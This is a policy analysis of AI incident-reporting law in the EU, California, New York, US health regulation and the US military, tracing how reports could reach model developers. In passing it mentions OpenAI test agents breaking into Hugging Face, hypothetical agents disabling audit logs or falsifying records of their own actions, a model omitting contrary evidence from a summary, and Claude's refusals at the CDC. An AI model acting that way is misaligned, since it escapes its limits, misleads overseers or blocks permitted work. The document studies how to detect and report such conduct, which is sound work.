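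New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave the time limit for reporting incidents as 72 hours when it announced the act in December 2025. Neither state requires deployers to report, but California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public, so a nurse or systems administrator could send one.

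### Reports so far

Mengesha and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counted China, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. The duty to tell the government may not cover a missing allergy warning, which is not obviously illegal content. The Digital Omnibus, the main legal change since May 2026, added no new class of organisations that must report.

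No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. In the EU, reports go to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them. They say the two state laws do not require public disclosure either, but SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which may provide the first figures.

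In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described the following month. OpenAI filed what is the best-known serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the incident reportable but warned that future ones may not be. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act exempts the testing of systems and models before they go on the market. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The case is a poor guide to how the law would work in a closed network, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and was able to investigate,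 and Hugging Face had its own reasons to look for intruders.

### An open-weight model in a hospital

Even once all the postponed rules apply, an open-weight model that a European hospital runs on its own server may not be high-risk if it only drafts discharge summaries. Drafting summaries is not on the list of sensitive uses, and whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its provider declares. If the model is not high-risk, neither Article 26 nor Article 73 applies, even if a missing allergy warning kills someone. The US Department of Veterans Affairs left a similar gap when it kept its chat tools out of its "high-impact" category.

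Emergency triage is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A hospital that builds its own triage tool from downloaded weights, or converts a general-purpose system to this use, is the provider of that tool. It must report serious incidents to the authority. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to inform the provider, but here the provider is the hospital itself. These articles do not require the hospital to tell the organisation that trained the model.

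If the hospital buys the tool from a software company, the hospital must inform that company, which must inform the authority. Again, neither has to inform the model's developer. Article 25 requires the software company and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical help the company needs from the developer to comply with the Act. This applies even to open-weight general-purpose models, but it does not require the company to report incidents to the developer. The developer might learn of a problem when the company asks for help, or when an authority asks the AI Office for information about the model.

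If the tool is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits the duty to report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries go through the separate reporting system for medical devices. A triage tool might be reportable under the AI Act if it discriminated against patients of one ethnic group, but would not be if it endangered everyone equally.

The developer may have its own duty under Article 55, though a model small enough for a hospital's server may fall below the threshold. Even if the model is above the threshold, the developer cannot track incidents that nobody reports to it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recognised that developers of open models may lack information about their models' effects. They suggested collecting usage data from the sites that host models for download.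 These data would help to estimate exposure but would not show what a model does in a hospital.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duty to report to the authority. A regulator could therefore learn of an incident even if the tool's maker has gone out of business.

### A proprietary model on a military network

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act probably still covers a triage tool in civilian hospitals even if an army hospital also buys it. The exclusion refers only to AI systems, whereas the one for scientific research also refers to models. A lawyer could therefore argue that Article 55 still binds a developer whose model is involved in a death in a military system, but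 only if the developer learns of the death.

SB 53 has no general military exclusion, although its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The main limit on its application to Claude on the Department of War's systems is what Anthropic can discover without access to prompts or risk scores. The law does not require the Department to report, so Anthropic could comply fully and never file a report about those copies of Claude.

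OpenAI's arrangement, which includes its own classifiers and security-cleared staff, makes the company more likely to discover an incident and so to acquire a duty to report it. This is a drawback of any duty that depends on awareness, because a developer that monitors its customers takes on legal obligations it could avoid by not monitoring them.

### The case for wider duties and the objections

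The most direct remedy is to require deployers to inform the model's developer as well as the regulator. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine American industries and argued that wide coverage matters most when knowledge is spread among many parties. In aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7% that others had also reported. The case for requiring deployers to report is stronger when the developer cannot observe the deployment, because the deployer then holds nearly all the evidence.

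Bommasani and colleagues also favoured reports from both sides, but mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. That division suits a service whose developer can see how people use it. In a closed network, the developer would have to report incidents it cannot see, while the users who hold the logs would not have to report anything. They also suggested exempting developers from some reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This would be a mistake for unobserved deployments, where the most important incidents to report are those that testing did not predict.

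One objection to wider duties is their cost. Bommasani and colleagues replied that organisations pay for reporting only when an event occurs. But to detect events in the first place, a hospital, for example, would have to pay for logs, monitoring software and staff to check false alarms. Regulators also need people to read the reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA expects its mandatory reporting programme to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues judged that the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

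Confidentiality is harder to resolve because a useful report may contain patient records, trade secrets or details of a military operation. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments keep reports confidential and share anonymised findings with other developers. Wei and Heim noted that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and holding organisations accountable, because people are reluctant to report to an agency that may fine them. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Article 26(5), by contrast, requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the regulator, which gives a cautious hospital a reason to delay identifying one.

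Broad duties can also produce so many worthless reports that the useful ones are hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues warned that this had happened in earlier systems with loose criteria, and recommended starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. But a list of harms would leave out misaligned acts that hurt no one. Lawmakers could instead name a few kinds of conduct, such as an agent disabling a log or falsifying a record of its own actions, and require deployers to report these to the developer whether or not harm followed. Such acts leave technical evidence and should be far rarer than near misses in general. This rule would not help with missing allergy warnings, because in any single summary they look like ordinary omissions.

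## How a report leaves a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own server to draft admission notes, and the model adds a false penicillin allergy to the note of a woman with a bloodstream infection. The doctor signs the note and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic, which permanently damages the woman's kidneys. A week later a pharmacist discovers that the patient took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, last year without trouble.

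No US federal rule requires anyone to report a model's misaligned behaviour to its developer unless the developer also made the tool that uses the model. If the tool is a medical device, the hospital must tell the company that makes it, and that company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But many AI tools in hospitals are not medical devices, and passing on a report about one of those is voluntary.

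### From the ward to the safety office

The pharmacist decides whether to file a report. FDA's rules put duties on hospitals and companies, not on individual clinicians, so the hospital's own policy determines whether she has to file one. She will correct the allergy record because the next doctor needs it. Filing an incident report takes longer, and she will mention the model only if she knows that it drafted the note.

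If she does suspect the model, the form may have no place to record it. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office found that a 2025 request to add AI to the form's list of causes had not led to a formal decision.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough.

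The hospital's legal deadline for reporting an event may start before its safety office learns of it. Under *21 CFR Part 803*, the federal regulation on device reports, a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical personnel do. Its ten working days would therefore start when the pharmacist discovers the event, and could run out while her report waits in a queue.

### What the hospital must report

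The safety office has to decide whether the tool is a medical device, whether it may have contributed to the harm, and how serious the harm was. The table below lists the American reporting duties from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Its last column gives the time limits in Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

| Event | US hospital | US manufacturer | EU manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
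| Death | To FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | To FDA, within 30 days | To the national authority, within 10 days |
| Serious injury | To the manufacturer, within 10 working days; to FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown | To FDA, within 30 days | Within 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it recurred | No duty | To FDA, within 30 days | Usually within 15 days |
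| Serious threat to public health | No separate duty | To FDA, within 5 working days, if the event requires remedial action | Within 2 days |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a hospital to report a death or serious injury once it has information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed, so the hospital does not have to prove that the tool caused the kidney damage. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent such impairment. The duty applies even though the doctor signed the note, because the regulation also covers events that involve user error.

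The hospital at first reports the injury only to the manufacturer, then includes it in a summary that it sends FDA each January. The summary could show FDA that a manufacturer failed to pass on a report, but FDA would not learn of a February injury from it for almost a year.

If the pharmacist had spotted the false allergy before the patient received any antibiotic, the hospital could have told FDA voluntarily through MedWatch, but it would have had no duty to tell anyone. The manufacturer must report dangerous malfunctions, but only those it learns about. This works fairly well for a broken infusion pump, because the hospital wants a repair and calls the manufacturer. Staff can delete a false sentence in a note themselves, so they have less reason to call. When the model runs on a closed server, the duty to report near misses therefore falls on a company that cannot see them.

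### What the manufacturer must do

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* starts the manufacturer's 30 days when it learns of a reportable event "from any source". A phone call from the pharmacist would be enough. The manufacturer must then investigate the event, evaluate its cause and obtain whatever information the hospital left out. If it cannot complete the report, it must explain why and describe what it tried.

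For a model on the hospital's server, the missing information includes the prompt, the output and the exact version. The privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital send patient details to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for safety purposes without the patient's consent. The manufacturer must ask for the missing information, but that duty does not give it a right to the hospital's logs. A cautious hospital may refuse to share them or may already have deleted them.

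The manufacturer also decides whether a fault is a reportable malfunction. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. That definition is fairly easy to apply to a pump that delivers twice the dose on its display. But if the manual for a note-drafting tool warns that some drafts contain errors and that a doctor must check them, the manufacturer could argue that a false allergy in one draft is within specification. It would still have to report the kidney damage, but it might not report a hundred false allergies that pharmacists caught in time.

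Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the category generally fits AI badly. A model may perform worse as the patient population changes, or fail one ethnic group while doing well on average, without any identifiable breakdown. A misaligned tendency would fit the category no better. The researchers could link only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to the 823 AI devices they studied.

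If the manufacturer built its tool on another company's model, Part 803 does not require it to inform that company. The manufacturer may do so anyway because it wants a better model. If it used open weights, it may have no contract with the developer and no agreed place to send a complaint.

### How late manufacturers report

Manufacturers often miss the 30-day deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from MAUDE, FDA's public database of adverse events involving medical devices. FDA received the reports between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date FDA received the report.

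In the study, 71% of the reports arrived on time, 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but this includes the 685,094 without usable dates. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were clearly late, including 1,004 reports of deaths and 198,051 of injuries.

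Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. More than half of the late reports concerned 13 devices from three manufacturers. Most companies can evidently meet the deadline, but one slow company can delay a large share of the reports. This could matter if a few suppliers come to sell most of the AI tools that hospitals use.

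The study measures only the manufacturer's part of the delay. A report counts as on time if it reached FDA within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event, even if the hospital took a year to notice it. Manufacturers also supply the dates, and the researchers could not check them or establish why reports were late. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers recommended warning letters and further enforcement. The outlet also cited Philips, which recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021. Journalists found that Philips had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying FDA.

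### Device reporting in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act leaves the reporting of most deaths and injuries from AI medical devices to the Medical Device Regulation. This regulation covers incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so a manufacturer might have to report a false allergy that a pharmacist caught in time. The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This rule suits a model whose individual errors look minor, but the manufacturer needs hospital data to notice the increase. The regulation does not require hospitals to report incidents. It requires member states to encourage staff and patients to do so, and some national laws go further.

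In the UK, health workers and patients can report suspected problems through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 and now covers medical devices, including software. Their reports are voluntary, but manufacturers must by law report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found no reporting process specific to AI devices. It also found that the public can search the UK regulator's collection of manufacturers' safety notices but not the underlying event reports. An outside researcher could therefore look for false allergy entries in MAUDE but not in the UK reports.

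### AI tools that are not medical devices

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the exclusion to software that helps clinicians make decisions. Software that analyses a scan or a heart tracing is still a device. Software that uses ordinary medical information to make recommendations to a health professional can fall outside the definition if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations.

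The 2026 guidance is more permissive than its predecessor. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA's 2022 guidance expected such software to offer more than one recommendation, but a single one can now be acceptable. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes one of FDA's new examples, a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules against this tool as long as a health professional stays involved and the tool does not analyse the image.

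These exclusions depend on clinicians catching the software's mistakes, which the physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often failed to do.

FDA also treats software that produces patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as outside the device definition, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A tool that only drafts admission notes probably falls outside it too. If so, Part 803 would not require the hospital to report the false allergy entry, even if the patient died, or the supplier to tell FDA about it. HIPAA's permission to send patient details to the manufacturer would not apply either, so the hospital would have to remove them or rely on a privacy contract with the supplier.

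General chat tools usually fall outside the rules, even when staff use them to write clinical notes, as they do at Veterans Affairs. This is because a product's status as a device depends on the purpose for which its supplier offers it. Hardian Health considers it unclear how the new guidance applies to such broad-use products.

For generative AI that does count as a device, FDA asks in an August 2026 discussion paper who should monitor products in use and how manufacturers should detect changes in another company's underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also describes a possible trade in which FDA would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. On a closed server, that trade would be safe only if the hospital did the monitoring or shared its records.

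The paper also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give FDA confidential information for reviewing products built on the model. This would help FDA understand the model, but the developer would not learn from it what happened in a hospital. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper does not change policy. More than 500 comments had arrived by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

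*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument for making companies test their products before release. It is weaker for later monitoring in a hospital the company cannot observe, because only the hospital has the evidence, even if the company has the expertise to evaluate it.

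### Systems that a hospital assembled itself

A hospital that builds its own tool from open weights may have no outside manufacturer to inform. MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting* notes that the US definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who assembles a device or initiates its specifications, so a hospital whose tool analyses heart tracings could itself be the manufacturer. Its safety office would report an injury to its own IT department, and the hospital would then owe the FDA a manufacturer's report. Hospitals could easily overlook this duty because few are likely to think of their IT department as a device manufacturer.

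If the tool only drafts notes, the hospital probably has no duty to report to the FDA in either role. The organisation that published the weights is unlikely to be the manufacturer in either case, because it supplied a general-purpose model and did not market the hospital's tool. The hospital could write to that organisation or post on the model's download page, but it would have to leave out the patient's details.

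European rules also treat hospitals that build their own devices differently from companies. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts them from most requirements if they meet conditions such as reviewing their experience with the device and correcting problems. A hospital could meet these conditions without telling the model's developer anything.

### Voluntary reports and confidentiality

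When no law requires a report, a hospital's lawyers may worry that sending one will help a patient sue. American hospitals can reduce this risk by reporting to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects reports of safety events from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation is confidential, and courts usually cannot use it as evidence. This protection does not cover the patient's original records.

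This confidentiality can also keep a report from the developer. The rules under the 2005 act let a hospital disclose protected material about an FDA-regulated product to FDA and to companies that must report to FDA. This exception does not cover a note-drafting tool that is not a medical device. The hospital would have to use another exception, for example by removing identifying details or getting consent from every health provider the material identifies. It could instead use the original records to write a separate account for the developer, but the act would not protect that account.

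ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that investigates medical technology problems, offers a more direct route. It has accepted confidential reports about devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it explicitly opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors and near misses, including unsafe behaviour in clinical or operational use. Its specialists investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, ECRI informs manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The pharmacist could use this route whether or not the tool counted as a device, and the developer could learn of the problem if ECRI worked out which model the tool used.

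ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and cannot give an error rate, but the large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals would struggle to report such events even if they wanted to.

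In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, proposed a broader voluntary system. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, advises hospitals to record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems, then report them confidentially, without identifying the hospital, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. Patient safety organisations or CHAI's planned Health AI Registry could play this role. The guidance covers administrative and note-writing tools as well as clinical ones, so it would include the false allergy entry. It also recommends a process for reporting errors to suppliers.

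The two organisations prefer voluntary reports partly because they fear that regulation would discourage innovation, and blinding should make hospitals more willing to report. But a developer that receives a fully blinded report cannot ask the hospital for the prompt or the model version. The independent organisation could solve this by keeping the hospital's contact details and passing on the developer's questions without naming the hospital, though the guidance does not describe such a procedure.

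There is little evidence so far that hospitals use the proposed system. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* lists the certification's five main areas, which include monitoring of safety performance but not incident reporting. CHAI's *Building Trust Together* says that a test version of the registry launched with founding partners in late 2025. It describes the registry as a place for model cards, which are standard descriptions of AI products, and a common intake pathway for suppliers and health systems. Neither organisation appears to have published a count of incident reports.

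## How a report leaves a defence network

On a classified network, the prompt, the output and even the subject of the work may be secret, so removing the secret parts of an incident report can leave very little to send to the developer. A hospital, by contrast, can remove the patient's name and send the rest.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst at a military command asks an AI model to summarise forty reports on whether a militia has moved missiles into a border town. Thirty-six reports support the claim and four contradict it, including one with satellite images of the supposed missile trucks unloading grain. The summary leaves out all four. Two days later a colleague mentions the images, and the analyst checks the sources and discovers the omission.

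The model may have made an error, or training may have rewarded it for summaries that readers rated as clear, and it may have learned to leave out details that make a conclusion less clear. The analyst cannot tell which, though the developer might be able to. But a report would first have to go through the command and usually a contractor, and no public US rule appears to require either to forward it.

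### Classification and need-to-know

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the basic rules for US classified information. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information for their work. A document that repeats or paraphrases classified information takes on the classification of its source. The analyst's account of the missing images is therefore probably classified at the same level as the images, and even a colleague with a Top Secret clearance may not be allowed to read it.

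The analyst can safely tell a supervisor who works on the same subject. The supervisor will want to correct the summary and warn whoever has read it, and may then consider the matter settled. To get the tool fixed, the analyst has to contact its maintainers, who may have clearances but no need to know about the militia. Intelligence agencies also mark some reports as not to be shared without the originating agency's permission. If the four missing reports came from three agencies, the command might need permission from all three before showing them to a software engineer.

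### The contractor between the user and the developer

The tool's maintainers often work for a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government and builds the tool around another developer's model. The contractor will sensibly check its own software first, because the search function may never have retrieved the four reports, or the contractor's instructions to the model may have limited every summary to half a page.

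Suppose the contractor finds that the omissions stop when it instructs the model to list the evidence against each conclusion. The customer is satisfied, and the contractor can close the complaint. But the tendency is still in the model's weights, and other contractors' tools may lack the instruction. The contractor gains little by telling the developer, and may worry that a record of the fault will count against it when its contract is up for renewal.

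A contractor can pass on the full report only to a developer that can lawfully receive it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance lets the company support classified projects but does not entitle it to any particular report, and its uncleared researchers cannot read classified reports. A small developer of open-weight models may have neither a clearance nor a contract, in which case it could receive only an unclassified version.

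### What a sanitised report can say

To sanitise a report, someone removes the secret parts, and an authorised official agrees that the rest is unclassified. The analyst's report might then read: "The model summarised forty documents of about two pages each. Thirty-six supported one conclusion and four contradicted it. The summary omitted all four, and did so again in three of five repeat runs." Together with the model's version number, this would give the developer a good idea of what to test. The developer still would not know whether the analyst's prompt had hinted at the expected answer, or whether the four omitted documents were unusually hard to read.

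The analyst could do better by rebuilding the case from invented material, such as forty fictional reports about whether a shipping company has moved cargo to a port. If the model leaves out the contrary evidence again, the developer gets a complete test case that contains no secrets. If the model includes that evidence this time, the invented reports may lack whatever triggered the omission. Rebuilding the case could take the analyst away from watching the militia for a day.

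Security officers may still object to releasing a sanitised report. The executive order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret, and fifty sanitised reports might show which commands use which model and for what. Officers may also want to keep a serious flaw secret, which can make it harder to report to the developer than a trivial one. An enemy who knew that the model drops minority evidence could plant enough false reports to make the truth the minority view. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment, but that would not rule out classifying the flaw to stop an enemy from exploiting it.

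### Existing channels for defects and accidents

The armed forces already have a way to tell manufacturers about faulty equipment. A mechanic who finds a cracked part can file a Product Quality Deficiency Report on Standard Form 368. Category I reports cover defects that could kill or injure someone, cause the loss of a weapon system or critically restrict combat readiness. Category II reports cover the rest. A screening office checks the report and forwards it to the office responsible for the item, which can ask the contractor to find the cause. The unit keeps the defective part as an exhibit for the investigators.

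This is the closest precedent for what the analyst needs, because the complaint goes back to the maker, who has to look for a cause. It works best when people can compare a part with its specification, but no specification is likely to state how much contrary evidence a summary must include. The exhibit would be the prompt and the output, which the command cannot send to the maker.

Government agencies and companies use the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program's database to warn one another about defective and counterfeit parts. A 2019 procurement rule required many contractors to report serious defects in widely used items within 60 days, but it exempted purchases of commercial products, which would probably include most general-purpose models. The database also accepts only unclassified information. A similar exchange for AI could still help contractors discover common problems, such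 as when three of them have each added an instruction to fix the same omission by a model.

The services also investigate safety mishaps, which are unplanned events that cause injury, illness or damage, and rank them by severity. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, a Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. The lower classes include less serious injuries, and their damage thresholds are $600,000 for Class B, $60,000 for Class C and $25,000 for Class D. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, which makes it easier for a pilot to admit a mistake.

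A misleading summary doesn't injure anyone by itself, so it would not fall into any of these classes. If the command relied on the summary and bombed the grain trucks, the military would probably treat the drivers' deaths as possible civilian casualties of a combat operation rather than as a safety mishap. Its investigators would ask whether the strike was lawful and who approved it, but they might never check what a model had left out of a summary several days earlier.

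An analyst who thinks superiors are ignoring the problem can go to an inspector general. The Pentagon's inspector general runs a hotline that can take classified complaints over classified networks, and federal law prohibits reprisals against people who use it. Inspectors general can examine records that no vendor could obtain, as the Veterans Affairs inspector general did with staff prompts. But they exist mainly to investigate fraud, waste and abuse, and they report to their departments and Congress. The developer would hear of their findings only if somebody chose to share them.

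### AI incidents in defence policy and law

The Pentagon has planned a system specifically for AI since at least November 2023, when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the department was building an "incident repository" to catalogue the problems its officials encountered. The department does not appear to have announced that the repository opened. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley described a proposal in Congress as "first-of-its-kind" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), which suggests that no department-wide system was working by then. A classified repository may exist, but a developer could not rely on it without knowing about it.

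Congress's annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The provisions the paper analyses cover matters such as security standards, long-term planning and notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons. None of them requires users to report AI incidents.

Section 1533 of the 2026 act comes closest, because it requires the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year, so a tool that serves a single intelligence team of forty would not qualify, however important it is. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few users. They also quote Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI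 strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A commander who shares that view may be reluctant to suspend a useful tool over four missing reports.

The proposal that Wiley described is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. In the committee's May 2026 draft, the section would create one program for the whole department to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an event in which an AI system:

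- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability; or
- could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

This definition suits misaligned behaviour much better than those in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. It would cover an agent that disabled an audit log against its instructions, even if nothing else went wrong that night. It would probably also cover the missing evidence if a commander could have acted on the summary.

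The draft would protect anyone who reports in good faith, including employees of subcontractors at any tier, from retaliation by the department. A designated official would decide whether each incident needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the official would require a written plan and proof that any mitigation in it was in place before operational use continued. The Pentagon would also give Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, which would include the number of incidents.

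The draft's one serious gap is that it never requires the Pentagon to tell the model's developer about an incident. It calls for a way to share logs and model information "as necessary to support analysis and response". An official could use this to involve the developer, or could decide that the contractor's extra instruction was enough. Requiring the Pentagon to send the developer at least a sanitised account of every department-wide incident would close most of the gap with little extra work.

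The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The news site MeriTalk reported that this version would establish the incident program. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate on its own version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's, and Congress had not finished work on the act by early December.

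The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would require reports in the opposite direction. Companies that supply frontier models would have to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model's weights or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report behaviour such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action, if that behaviour posed a significant risk and they had not already disclosed it.

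Such reports would help a command that cannot see the developer's research. If a developer found in its own tests that a model hid contrary evidence, analysts could search their old summaries for the same problem. But the bill would not require the Pentagon to report incidents to the developer. When the department discovered an incident, it would have seven days to notify the armed services committees in Congress, so senators could learn of a misaligned act before the developer did.

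A mandatory system might also produce better evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory, federally overseen repository because it would collect validated, first-hand reports. The paper also suggests linking reports to registries of AI systems. At the Pentagon, such a link could reveal that two tools with different names and contractors use the same model.

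### How complete military reports are

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents the military reports, but auditors have examined its older reporting systems. For its 2016 report *Counterfeit Parts*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeit parts in the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Most came from contractors. The Pentagon was not checking whether its own agencies reported as required, and had no standard for how much evidence they needed before reporting. Some agencies also restricted reports to government readers, so companies that might have had the same parts in stock did not get the warning.

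GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) describes a different weakness. The services' safety centres did not collect data consistently, which made it harder to compare mishaps and their causes across the department. The military will probably have more trouble keeping consistent records of bad AI summaries than of aircraft crashes, which are expensive and hard to hide, and which it has investigated for generations.

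Neither audit estimated how many events went unreported. An outsider needs a separate count to do that. The best-known military example is the count of civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The US-led coalition acknowledged killing a little over 1,400 civilians. Airwars, a London-based monitoring group, estimated that coalition strikes had probably killed at least 8,000, nearly six times as many.

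The two counts relied on different evidence. Airwars collected local news, social media posts and the names of the dead, graded the strength of each allegation, and checked whether the coalition had reported strikes nearby. The coalition compared allegations with its strike records and aerial video, and accepted those it judged more likely than not to be true. It rarely visited the sites or interviewed witnesses. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in *Foreign Policy* in September 2017 that outside reports of casualties were "vastly inflated". The military's supporters could also point out that Airwars had no access to the coalition's intelligence and that Islamic State had reasons to exaggerate.

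For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of the *New York Times* visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq to check the official count of civilian deaths. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Strikes in the area they chose may have killed civilians more often than average, but that alone can't easily explain so large a difference. The coalition could miss deaths without concealing any, because aerial video does not show who is inside a building.

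The ratio between the two counts gives only an imprecise reporting fraction for airstrikes, and it does not give one for AI. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who can check the reports. A bombed house leaves rubble, relatives and photographs that outsiders can find. If a model omits evidence from a classified summary, that evidence exists only in the command's own files, so no group like Airwars can produce a rival count.

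### What Anthropic's positive feedback means

Anthropic told the California court that its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. The company had an interest in saying so because it was defending its reputation, but the government did not contest the claim.

Yet Anthropic also heard about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped to fix them. Either it did not count the refusals as feedback on performance, or its statement about "only positive feedback" was slightly too broad.

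The refusals were also very easy to report, because they repeatedly stopped people from working and involved a commercial version of Claude. The agency wanted a fix that only the developer and its partners could supply, and the judge found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The case is good evidence that a complaint can get from a government user to a developer, even through other companies. It is weak evidence about whether a developer would learn of a flawed summary on a classified network if the summary looked fine to everyone who read it.

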